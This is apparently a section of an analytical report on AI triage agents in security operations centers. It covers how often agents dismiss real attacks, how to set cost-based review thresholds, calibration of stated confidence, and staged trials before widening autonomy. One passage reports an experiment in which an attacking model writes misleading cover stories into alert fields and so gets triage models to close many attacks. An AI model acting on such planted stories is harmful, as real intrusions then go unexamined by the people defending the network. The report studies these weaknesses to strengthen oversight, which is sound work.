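Turcotte and colleagues report less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In the paper's other tests, the false negative rate is the share of alerts needing investigation that AACT closes. If the same definition applies here, and if 13 percent of alerts needed investigation, as in the data Sophos used to develop the system, AACT wrongly closed between 5,000 and 6,000 alerts in six months. Most of these mistakes seem to have done little harm, because in all but two cases the same security event also triggered other alerts, which AACT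 did pass on. Analysts' earlier labeling mistakes caused both exceptions.

Analysts may not get this second chance with a phishing email, because one employee's report can be the only warning. The researchers also took the analysts' decisions as correct when they calculated the 1.36 percent, so it leaves out any attack that both AACT and the analyst dismissed. Two of the three researchers work for Sophos, but the paper reports a missed-threat rate and explains how it was measured, which many vendors don't do.

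Rapid7 (2025), another security company, reports a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its triage system. A system that closed every alert would close 100 percent of the benign ones, so the figure means little without the share of real attacks that the system also closes. *Carbon Filter* (2025) also measures saved work, reporting that its filter for laptop and server alerts, which thousands of customers use, cuts false alerts by 82 percent or more.

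A promotional page from Microsoft reports that St. Luke's University Health Network saves nearly 200 hours a month because the agent handles thousands of false-positive phishing alerts. If the agent handles those thousands each month, it saves at most about six minutes per alert, well below Microsoft's upper figure of 30 minutes. The page doesn't give the number of real threats that the agent closed.

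Elastic, which sells security software, uses triage agents in its own SOC but has analysts close each case, often with one click in Slack. In 92 percent of cases, the agent's verdict now matches the reason the analyst gives for closing the case, up from 60 percent before Elastic gave the agents more context. Like Red Canary's 94 percent, this figure doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms. The Slack button is labeled "Close Case: AI Correct," which makes agreeing the quickest choice and may raise the figure.

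### Why agents close cases they should pass on

Under the protocol, reviewers can't make up for an agent that misses too many attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, examined how agents come to dismiss real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network under attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. LLM agents built to five common designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had to search the network's records and then dismiss or escalate each alert.

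Every design dismissed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. About 92 percent of the best design's dismissals were still correct, because most alerts were benign. A SOC that checked only the accuracy of the agent's benign verdicts could easily overlook how many attacks it dismissed.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless. ReAct, a design that chooses each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. The agents also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though a dismissed alert may never get another look.

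Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that makes it harder to dismiss an alert. One agent collects evidence and commits to a verdict, another challenges it, and a third acts as judge. The judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts (7 of 225) and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14 percent for the earlier designs.

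The judge overruled the first agent 31 times, and each time it correctly dismissed a false alarm. The first agent must therefore have already flagged every attack that AIDA caught, so the challenge and the judge don't explain why AIDA missed fewer attacks. The improvement probably came from how the first agent gathered and weighed evidence.

The test was also easier than the number of alerts suggests. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither produced any benign alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, though nobody could have known this in advance. AIDA's 3.1 percent is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely close cases in a real SOC. The failure of the five ordinary designs is more informative, although GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models may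 do better.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second recorded attack, and it missed one of the 20 attack alerts among the 337 total. The first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the records, so it found nothing except the original alert. The challenger and the judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the case.

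## The case for choosing reviews by confidence and cost

A company newsletter and a well-made fake invoice can both receive a benign verdict. An analyst who confirms every verdict has to read both. Under the resolve-benign protocol, the agent closes both. With selective review, the agent closes the newsletter, where its confidence is very high, and passes the invoice to an analyst.

Researchers call this selective classification and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the agent decides alone, and selective risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. A stricter standard for closing cases should lower both, so analysts review more cases and the SOC misses fewer threats. The right standard depends on what a review costs and how much harm it can prevent.

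### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a case the agent calls benign is really malicious, and C the cost of missing a threat. If the agent closes the case, the expected cost is p × C. A review costs c, and the analyst catches a malicious case with probability q, the catch rate. With a review, the SOC therefore pays c for certain and still loses C if the case is malicious and the analyst overlooks it, which adds p × (1 − q) × C. The review is the cheaper choice when

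p × q × C > c

or, put as a threshold, when p is greater than c / (q × C).

Suppose a review takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $10, and a missed threat costs $5,000 on average. The $5,000 would be about right if one missed threat in 1,000 led to a breach at IBM's average of $4.88 million and the rest did no harm. In Microsoft's trial, reviewers caught 54 percent of missed threats when they saw the agent's verdict and 83 percent when they worked without AI. At those rates, a review saves more than it costs if the chance that the agent missed a threat is above 0.37 percent for reviewers who see the verdict, or 0.24 percent for reviewers who work without AI.

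Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly call a share f of benign cases malicious, and each of these mistakes costs F to clear up, a review pays when

p × q × C > c + (1 − p) × f × F

In the trial, f was 14 percent for analysts who saw the verdicts and 35 percent for those without AI. F is $30 at Microsoft's upper figure of 30 minutes per case.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Threshold, ignoring false alarms | Threshold, including false alarms |
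|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the agent's verdict | 54% | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Works without AI | 83% | 0.24% | 0.49% |

The two thresholds are almost the same once false alarms are included. The analysts who worked without AI caught more threats, but they also flagged more harmless emails for their colleagues to clear.

All four thresholds are low. In the illustrative batch of 1,000 reported emails, 24 of the 882 benign verdicts (2.7 percent) were wrong, so reviewing all of them would be worth the cost. If only 10 of the 1,000 emails were malicious, about 0.2 percent of the benign verdicts would be wrong, and the agent could close all of those cases without review. At these costs, even the dismissals made by AIDA, the cautious system that Tsegai and colleagues built, would need review. In their main test, 0.7 percent of its dismissals were wrong, which is above every threshold in the table.

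Selective review saves money when individual cases differ widely from the average. A SOC might find that most of its benign verdicts are almost certainly right and that a small group contains most of the mistakes. C also varies. An email to someone who can approve payments could do far more damage than the same email to a trainee, so it deserves a review at a lower p. If the analyst reviews a case only after the agent has closed it, C should include only the damage that the analyst can still prevent.

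### Checking the agent's probabilities

The rule requires a value for p. The agent's own estimate is the obvious source, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated. A SOC can check this with a reliability table, which groups cases by the agent's stated chance and compares that chance with the observed rate in each group. The table below shows invented results for the 882 benign verdicts.

| Stated chance of being malicious | Cases | Malicious cases to expect | Malicious cases found | Actual share |
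|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 200 | 4.0 | 6 | 3.0% |
| 8% | 82 | 6.6 | 12 | 14.6% |

The error in the first row does the most harm. At the agent's figure of 0.1 percent, a review prevents an expected loss of $2.70 and costs about $14, including false alarms, so the SOC lets the agent close all 600 cases. At the true rate of 1 percent, a review prevents an expected loss of $27. Reviewing all 600 cases would cost about $8,500 and catch about three of the six threats, preventing $16,200 in expected losses. By believing the agent, the SOC loses about $7,700 on every 1,000 reports, and the loss doesn't appear in its records because nobody opens those cases.

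The usual summary of a reliability table is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group, one takes the gap between the stated chance and the actual share, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |actual share − average stated chance|

Here the ECE is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. That would normally count as good calibration, but the SOC is making the wrong decision about 600 of its 882 cases. The standard calculation also groups cases into ten equal ranges, starting with 0 to 10 percent. All three rows and every threshold calculated above would fall into that first range. A SOC that wants to use the review rule should use much narrower ranges around its own threshold.

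Recalibration can correct the numbers without changing the agent. In one common method, Platt scaling, an analyst takes cases with known answers and fits a curve that converts the stated probability into a corrected one:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × s + B))

Here s is the log-odds of the stated probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the fitting procedure chooses A and B to match the known outcomes as closely as possible. A stated 0.1 percent has log-odds of −6.9 and 1 percent has −4.6, so with A = 1 and B = 2.3, the curve turns a stated 0.1 percent into 1 percent. As long as A is positive, the cases stay in the same order of probability. Platt scaling can therefore correct an agent that is consistently overconfident, but not one whose confident verdicts are wrong as often as its less confident ones.

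### How well language models state their confidence

The most direct recent test, *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026), measured phishing detection on 1,500 labeled emails. It compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns a decision and a confidence value but no text. Each language model gave a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The language models had expected calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.22, and Jev's was just under 0.16. The language models' stated chance of phishing therefore differed from the actual rate by an average of 16 to 22 percentage points, while the thresholds above are all below one percentage point.

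These results probably don't carry over directly to benign verdicts. Jev made about 305 mistakes, calculated from the published rates, and 290 of them were false alarms. The language models also had more false alarms than missed threats, so the ECE mostly reflects how overconfident the models were when they called an email phishing. Nearly half of the emails were malicious, a far larger share than in a normal queue. The models saw only details such as the sender, the subject line and the number of spelling errors, and Malik and colleagues ran each model once.

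Malik and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate), where lower is better. Unlike ECE, it penalizes a program that gives every email the same 49.3 percent chance of being phishing. Such a program would score 0.25. The language models scored between 0.18 and 0.23, and Jev scored 0.17, so the stated probabilities contained some information, but not much.

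Studies of related security tasks found similar results. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that when developers keep only code with a confidence of at least 0.8, much less than 80 percent of it is secure. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of how language models extract information from threat reports, warns against confusing three properties of a model: giving the same answer each time, being right more often when confident than when hesitant, and stating probabilities that match the outcomes. A SOC that sets a threshold for p needs the third property, which a model can lack even if it has the other two.

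Training can remove all useful information from a model's stated confidence. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's logs, injected attacks and had language models triage the resulting alerts. The small models Canale trained for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every example in their training data had that number. No recalibration method can separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones if they all have the same score. Canale suggested calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model internally assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

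### What a threshold of 90 percent means

Some triage systems, such as Sophos's AACT, let the SOC set the minimum confidence required to close a case. Microsoft's agent gives one of two labels without a numerical score, so customers cannot set such a threshold.

A customer who can choose the confidence level at which an agent closes cases should first find out what that confidence measures. If it is well calibrated, a 90 percent setting allows the agent to close cases with up to a 10 percent chance of being malicious, about 27 times the 0.37 percent threshold. With a $10 review and a catch rate of 54 percent, that setting makes sense only if a missed threat costs less than about $185. To apply the 0.37 percent threshold, the customer would have to require 99.63 percent confidence, and a model that writes its confidence in round numbers may never distinguish that from 99 percent.

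Canale tested such settings in a simulation. At first, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, could close any alert it called benign with at least 0.7 confidence. Of the 39 attacks that earlier detection stages had found, 17 disappeared from the analysts' queue. Canale then raised the minimum to 0.9 and barred the model from closing any alert with a separate risk score of 0.9 or more. This returned six of the 17 attacks to the queue, along with 4.6 more false alarms a day. The model still closed the alerts for the other 11 attacks, stating at least 0.9 confidence that they were benign.

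A threshold based on costs can do much better, at least in a calculation. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Under that assumption, escalating every alert with a calibrated probability of attack above 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1 percent, minimizes the expected cost. The review rule would give 10 percent with the same ratio and a perfect reviewer, because it counts the cost of every review, including reviews of malicious cases. The thresholds above are far lower because the example made a missed threat 500 times as costly as a review. Chowdhury and Tanvir applied their threshold to a public set of recorded network traffic, using two conventional statistical classifiers and no language model.

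| Classifier and escalation rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw probability of 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, raw probability of 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated probability of 9.1% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, raw probability of 50% or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
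| Random forest, raw probability of 70% or more | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, calibrated probability of 9.1% or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir used thresholds in place of human analysts, and a study with 40 people is only planned. They present the 70 percent rule as the behavior of analysts who rely too much on a raw confidence score, and the 9.1 percent rule as the effect of a better display. The best rule uses both calibrated probabilities and a much lower threshold than the others, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The lower threshold alone could account for much of the improvement. The rule also escalates cases that the classifier finds especially uncertain, between 45 and 55 percent, but this safeguard had no effect because those cases were already far above the 9.1 percent threshold.

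The results still support the modest claim that the same classifier can miss thousands of attacks or fewer than a hundred, depending on its threshold, and that 50 percent is a poor threshold when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

### Choosing cases when there aren't enough hours

The rule so far is for a SOC that can buy another hour of an analyst's time whenever that hour is worth $60. A team with fixed staff may have more cases above the threshold than it can review. If reviews take about the same time, the team should rank cases by the expected saving, p × q × C − c − (1 − p) × f × F, and review them from highest to lowest until the hours run out or the saving reaches zero.

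The reliability table covers 882 benign verdicts. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 82 cases with a stated 8 percent chance of being a threat would take about 14 hours. Reviewers who see the agent's verdicts would catch six or seven threats among them, compared with about one if they picked 82 benign verdicts at random. The next 200 cases would take another 33 hours and yield about three more threats, and the last 600 would take 100 hours and also yield about three.

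A team with only 14 hours doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose which verdicts to review. The agent's probabilities were wrong in every row, but they put the cases in the right order. Poor calibration matters much more to a team that has to decide when to stop reviewing than to one that always runs out of time first.

Differences in potential cost (C) can change the order in which cases should be reviewed. At a catch rate of 54 percent, reviewing a case with a 0.5 percent chance of being malicious and a potential cost of $50,000 has an expected benefit of $135. The expected benefit is only $32 for a case with a 3 percent chance and a potential cost of $2,000. An agent that ranks cases only by how suspicious they look would put the second case first.

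### Sending analysts the cases they are good at

A low confidence score means the agent may be wrong, but an analyst may do no better. If an email contains an encrypted attachment that nobody can open, a review may achieve little. An invoice from a supplier the company has dropped may mislead the agent but be easy for an analyst to judge. A method called learning to defer tries to send each case to the agent or the analyst, whichever is more likely to get it right.

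*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the history of this approach. In 1970 C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to decide when they are uncertain. In 2018 Madras and colleagues also took the human's performance into account, training one model to classify cases and another to choose whether the classifier or the human decides. The training penalizes the classifier's errors on the cases it decides and the human's errors on the rest, and adds a fixed penalty for each case handed to the human.

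The original method is hard to train because it needs a human decision on every training case. The fraud analysts whom Leitão and colleagues use as an example see perhaps 5 percent of purchases, chosen because they are difficult. A SOC that follows the resolve-benign protocol is in a worse position, because it has no analyst decisions on the cases that the agent closed, which are the ones it would need to learn about. Leitão and colleagues also point out that the method would send everything to the best analyst, who can't read it all.

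Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) address some of these problems in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system needs only one analyst's decision per training case. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the cost of errors within everyone's workload limits. In fraud detection tests with nine synthetic analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4 percent on average. For alert triage, Ndichu and colleagues list learning to defer among the methods for ranking alerts, but only a small part of the research they survey, across all methods, comes from working SOCs.

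A simpler approach is to measure the reviewers' accuracy and include it in the review rule. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a problem unrelated to security, predicting which days the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. A missed warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm three and a review one. For a prediction of "not warm," the paper's rule is the same as the review rule with false alarms included, if the reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of day. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, whereas real reviewers presumably make more mistakes on hard cases.

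Review raised overall accuracy only when the reviewer was right more than about 93 percent of the time, which was the model's own accuracy on the days it passed to the reviewer. With a reviewer who was right 70 percent of the time, a rule that accounted for the reviewer's errors cost 1.56 units a day, compared with 1.99 for a rule that assumed a perfect reviewer. But Yu and colleagues could cut the cost to 0.60 without any reviews by making the model more likely to predict a warm day.

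A phishing reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the agent to be worth using, despite the 93 percent figure. On the 882 benign verdicts, the agent is right 97 percent of the time. Reviewers who see its verdicts would be right only about 85 percent of the time, because they would raise 120 false alarms, but they would also catch 13 threats that the agent missed. At $5,000 per threat, that would save $65,000, while the reviews and false alarms together would cost about $12,400. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts both kinds of mistake equally, and a missed threat costs much more than a false alarm.

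Yu and colleagues also compared a plain confidence rule with a model that combined six signals of uncertainty. The combined model ranked predictions by risk of error slightly better, but its cost was higher, at 0.57 units a day compared with 0.42. When they repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models, each approach had the lower cost for six. This is a reason for a SOC to try recalibrating the agent's own confidence before building something more elaborate.

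### Rare threats and confident mistakes

Many SOCs may never have enough known threats to check p near the review threshold. If analysts examine n closed cases and find no threat, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of threats is below about 3/n. To show that it is below the threshold of 0.37 percent, they would have to examine about 810 cases without finding a threat, which takes 135 hours at ten minutes each. If they catch only 54 percent of threats, they would need to examine about 1,500. The threshold is lower for threats that cost more. For a threat that costs $500,000, it falls to 0.0037 percent, and even analysts who catch every threat would have to examine about 81,000 cases.

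Confident mistakes are a more serious objection, because selective review skips them. In AIDA, the agent that challenges each proposed verdict also rates the strength of its challenge from 0 to 1. The rating was at least 0.8 for all 31 verdicts that the final judge overturned, including one in which the first agent was 95 percent confident that a series of ordinary mailbox logins was an attack. The rating therefore identified false alarms very well. But it was never above 0.2 for the seven attacks that AIDA missed, so a SOC that sent analysts only the strongly disputed cases would have caught none of them.

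Attackers can also try to create confident mistakes. Canale had a language model write cover stories into the parts of an alert that an attacker controls, such as a command line that claimed to be a health check. The attacking model received only the verdict and could try again. Within eight attempts, the cover stories led Flash-Lite to close 56 percent of the attacks that it had not already closed by itself. The figure was 30 percent when closing required the higher confidence and a low risk score. For Gemini 4, a stronger model, the figures were 17 percent and 8 percent. These samples were small, but even a model that is well calibrated in ordinary use can be misled by a story written to deceive it.

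Supporters of selective review reply that analysts can open cases for reasons other than the agent's confidence. A SOC can add severity rules, so that an analyst reads every case involving an administrator's account or a payment, even if the agent is confident that it is harmless. Canale tested a complete system of this kind, in which severe signals and alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection stages found 127 attacks. Of these, 102 went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the model hid none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

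The system did less well on three new periods, in which the model caused four attacks to be missed. Severity rules also work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For types of attack that Canale had not used when tuning the detection rules, the whole system found only 14 of 81. As in Sophos's system, having a second chance to catch an attack also helped. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but in the first three periods each of those attacks had triggered another alert.

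Another safeguard is to send analysts any case that looks unlike the ones used for calibration. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations, this check flagged every day at every station, so every case needed review. That is safe, but a SOC whose email changes noticeably, for instance after a merger, could have to review its whole queue again.

A random sample of closed cases can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, because every closed case has some chance of being reviewed. It also provides the known answers needed for calibration. But if an agent closes 600 of every 1,000 reports and analysts check 5 percent of those, they review only 30 cases. Even if the reviewers made no errors and found no threats, the SOC would have to process about 27,000 reports to reach the 810 cases it needs, and by then the agent or the attacks may have changed.

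## The case for a monitored trial before autonomy is widened

If an agent closes 600 reports a month and analysts check 5 percent of them, the SOC needs more than two years to check 810 closed cases. Supporters of a monitored trial want analysts to do most of the checking during an initial period. The SOC would then let the agent close cases only where the results were good enough.

Published evidence supports starting cautiously. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the research they surveyed doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also reports that there is little documentation beyond marketing material on how commercial SOC assistants operate. Buyers who want to know how often an agent is wrong will probably have to test it on their own cases.

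### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, inspired by those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI system does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Handle every alert themselves |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests next steps | Make every decision |
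| 2 | Prepares a response and waits | Approve or reject it |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks alone | Supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | Runs most operations alone | Audit the results and set policy |

One agent can work at two levels of autonomy. Microsoft's phishing agent closes benign cases on its own (Level 3), but analysts approve the remedies for malicious ones (Level 2). A decision to move an agent up a level should therefore specify which verdicts and kinds of alert it covers.

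Mohsin and colleagues also give formulas for how much autonomy a task should have:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

trust = α₁ × explainability + α₂ × past performance + α₃ × (1 − uncertainty)

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the three α weights add up to 1. Greater complexity or risk lowers the autonomy a task gets, and greater trust raises it.

Good explanations can make up for a bad record in the trust score. Suppose complexity, risk and both λ weights are 0.5, and the three parts of trust count equally. An agent with perfect explanations, no uncertainty and the worst possible record then has a trust score of 0.67 and an autonomy score of 0.83, which is above the range of 0.7 to 0.8 for Level 3. Other weights would give other results, but a SOC that wants autonomy to follow local evidence should require an acceptable measured error rate, whatever the agent's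 other scores. Mohsin and colleagues come closer to this when they recommend starting with limited autonomy. In their example, a new malware detector only monitors at first and takes an active role once the SOC has confirmed its accuracy.

### From silent running to named alert types

Papers on related subjects recommend a similar sequence. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, recommends starting with replays of past incidents. The system then investigates live alerts in a read-only "shadow mode," later acts under supervision, and finally acts alone within narrow limits. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) also proposes a shadow-mode pilot, with limited data, analyst oversight and no automated response. *AgentSOC* (2026), which describes a prototype SOC agent, recommends a dry-run mode with full logs and human approval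 of high-risk actions. All of this is design advice, and nobody seems to have compared SOCs that introduced an agent in stages with SOCs that didn't.

A triage agent's first live stage is silent running. The agent classifies every case, but the analysts working on the queue can't see its verdicts. They do the same work as before, so the SOC loses no protection and their judgment stays independent. That independence matters because analysts in Microsoft's experiment caught 83 percent of the threats the agent missed when they worked without AI, but only 54 percent when they could see its verdicts.

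The SOC can't treat the analysts' answers as correct, though. If its analysts had the same error rates as those in the experiment who worked without AI, silent running on the illustrative batch of 1,000 reports would produce about 350 disagreements between analyst and agent. In about 300 of them, the analyst would have called a harmless email malicious. Scored against those answers, the agent's recall would appear to be 21 percent instead of 80. A SOC's own analysts would surely raise fewer false alarms than the outsiders in the experiment, but somebody still has to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent. At ten minutes each, 350 disagreements would take about 58 hours. Even then, about four of the 24 threats in this batch would stay hidden because both the analyst and the agent missed them.

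In the second stage, analysts see each of the agent's verdicts with its explanation, and confirm or correct it before the case closes. They learn how the agent works, and their corrections can improve it. This stage measures the agent's accuracy less reliably than silent running does, because analysts overlook more threats when they see a benign verdict.

In the third stage, the agent closes the cases it calls benign, and analysts check a random sample of them. In the fourth, it closes cases without routine review, but only for alert types on which it has done well. Other types stay at an earlier stage.

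Microsoft's agent partly fits this plan. An administrator can individually switch alert types on and off, including reported emails, three identity alerts and dozens of cloud alerts. But once the administrator has chosen the alert types and assigned an identity and permissions in the setup wizard, the agent runs on new alerts and closes those it classifies as benign. A SOC that wants a silent stage would have to improvise, for instance by having an analyst promptly judge copies of the reported emails with the verdicts removed.

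### What the trial is for besides measurement

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in introducing an agent. It lists missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations and hidden correction work by employees among the problems shadow mode reveals. In a SOC, the missing data might be the backup schedule that would explain a large transfer at night. Hidden correction work is harder to notice. If an analyst fixes a wrong verdict without recording it, the agent's record looks better than it is, so analysts should log every correction during the trial, even trivial ones.

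The trial is also the time to tune the agent, since analysts are already reviewing every verdict. However, a SOC shouldn't measure the agent on the cases it used for tuning. If analysts correct 30 mistakes and then run the same emails again, the agent may do well only because the corrections describe those emails. The SOC should stop tuning and then test the agent on cases that arrive afterwards. Microsoft's agent accepts feedback only on email and collaboration alerts, so if a trial shows that it lacks context for cloud or identity alerts, analysts can't supply that context through feedback.

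Analysts should also learn from the trial where the agent fails, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show. Tsegai and colleagues found that several common agent designs tend to dismiss an alert when their searches return nothing. An analyst who has seen this happen a few times will know to check whether a confident benign verdict is based on any records.

### What vendors say about length and stopping

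Vendor advice on these trials is sensible but vague. Abnormal AI's *Triage Agent* (2026), published by a company that sells email security, recommends a "monitor-only calibration period" in which analysts compare the agent's findings with their own. The SOC would then give the agent autonomy in high-confidence, low-impact cases and widen that autonomy as measured performance allows. Abnormal AI doesn't say how long the period should last or which results should end it.

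In *Phishing Triage Agent in Defender XDR*, Microsoft trainer Jacques_GuibertDeBruet (2025) describes a rollout in which the SOC submits one simulated phishing report to test the workflow, then monitors classification accuracy, false positives and the reduction in workload. One report can show that the parts are connected, but it provides almost no information about how often the agent is wrong. Both vendors list accuracy and false positives among the things to measure, but not missed threats. Microsoft's own deployment guidance for the phishing agent rates the setup effort as medium and the effect on users as high, but doesn't mention a trial period.

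The agent's performance page doesn't help much either, because it covers activity, speed and computing capacity but not accuracy. A card above the incident queue counts the incidents the agent has addressed, going back at most 30 days. Microsoft suggests using this data to support decisions about scaling automation. The feedback page lists the verdicts that analysts changed, and a SOC could count them by hand, but the list can only include cases that somebody reopened.

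*The Integrator Advantage* sets a length of 90 days for a company's first agent project. The period is meant to be short enough to prevent endless planning, and is not based on how many cases the company will see in that time.

### How many cases a trial needs

A SOC can work out the length from the claim it wants to support. The 3/n rule for n benign verdicts without a missed threat is an approximation, and the exact 95 percent upper bound is

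1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers check a sample of 300 benign verdicts and find no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the agent's error rate for those verdicts is just under 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, reviewers who catch every threat would find no errors in such a sample no more than one time in 20. If reviewers catch only 54 percent of threats, which is more realistic, the bound rises to about 1.8 percent. The illustrative batch of 1,000 reports has 882 benign verdicts, so the agent could be missing as many as nine threats with perfect reviewers, or 16 with realistic ones.

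Passing the test of 300 verdicts is less reassuring when few reports are malicious. If 1 percent are malicious and reviewers catch 54 percent of threats, an agent that called every report benign would still pass about one time in five.

For this reason, a trial should also measure recall. If an agent's true recall were 95 percent, its chance of finding all the malicious cases in a set of 59 would be less than 5 percent (0.95^59 = 0.048), so finding all 59 supports the claim that its recall is above 95 percent. At a base rate of 11.8 percent, the SOC needs about 500 reports to get 59 malicious ones.

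| Recall to be shown | Malicious cases needed with no misses | Malicious cases needed with one miss | Reports needed for no misses, 11.8% malicious | Reports needed for no misses, 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | about 250 | 2,900 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 500 | 5,900 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | about 2,500 | 29,900 |

If 11.8 percent of reported emails are malicious, a SOC with 1,000 reports a month could collect enough malicious emails for the middle row in about two weeks. A SOC with 100 reports a month would need five months. In 90 days, the smaller SOC would receive about 35 malicious emails, enough to support a claim of 90 percent recall but not 95 percent. A trial should therefore end after a set number of malicious cases rather than on a set date.

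The SOC should also fix that number, and the number of misses it will accept, before the trial starts. An agent with a recall of 95 percent will pass the 59-case test about one time in 20. If the SOC keeps running new batches until one is clean, that agent has about a 40 percent chance of passing within ten batches. A failed test doesn't prove that an agent is bad, because even one with a recall of 98 percent would find all 59 only 30 percent of the time. Accepting one miss in 93 cases raises that agent's chance of passing to 44 percent but makes the trial longer.

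These calculations assume the cases are independent, but phishing emails often aren't. If 40 of the 59 emails are copies of the same fake delivery notice, the agent has passed a test closer to 20 cases, so the SOC should count campaigns as well as emails.

When attacks are rare, a SOC can add malicious cases to the trial by replaying attacks from its own records or seeding the queue with test cases whose answers it already knows. This saves months, but old attacks are probably easier to identify than new ones. The link in last year's phishing email, for example, may now be on every blocklist the agent checks.

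### Why checking malicious verdicts isn't enough

A SOC might run the trial under the resolve-benign protocol to save time. In the illustrative batch, analysts would then find that 94 of the 118 malicious verdicts are right, which gives the agent's precision.

Analysts who review only the 118 cases the agent escalated would learn nothing about its recall, because those cases look the same however many threats the agent wrongly marked benign. Its recall is 100 percent if it missed none, 80 percent if it missed 24, and 32 percent if it missed 200. To find out which is true, someone has to review cases the agent marked benign.

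Imperfect reviewers make an agent's recall look better than it is, even when they read everything, because threats that both the agent and the reviewers miss are never counted. An agent with 80 percent recall would appear to have 88 percent if reviewers caught 54 percent of the threats it missed, and 83 percent if they caught 83 percent of them. This is another reason to measure recall during silent running.

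Reviewing every benign verdict is affordable for reported emails. In a trial of 500 reports, the agent would call about 441 benign. At ten minutes each and the assumed rate of $60 an hour, reviewing them would take 74 hours and cost about $4,400. That is slightly less than the $5,000 assumed earlier for a single missed threat. The agent in the example would miss about 12 threats, and the reviewers would catch at least half of them. Even after adding the cost of the reviewers' false alarms, the trial would probably save more than it cost, even if no one used its measurements. For raw alerts, where attacks may be thousands of times rarer, no trial of realistic length could collect 59 real attacks.

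### Benchmarks as a substitute for local evidence

A SOC that can't collect enough cases may look instead to published tests, which have an advantage over local trials because the researchers know which cases are malicious. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes 135 network alerts from two public collections. An AI agent received each alert with a recording of the network traffic and had to decide whether the alert was genuine.

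| Model | First set: attacks found | First set: false alerts recognized | Second set: attacks found | Second set: false alerts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

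GPT-5's accuracy was 98 percent on the first set and 97 percent on the second, where it missed one of the five attacks. By the same reasoning as in the trial calculations, finding four of five attacks is compatible with a true recall as low as 34 percent. Across both sets, GPT-5 found 52 of 55 attacks, which supports a recall above about 86 percent on attacks of these kinds.

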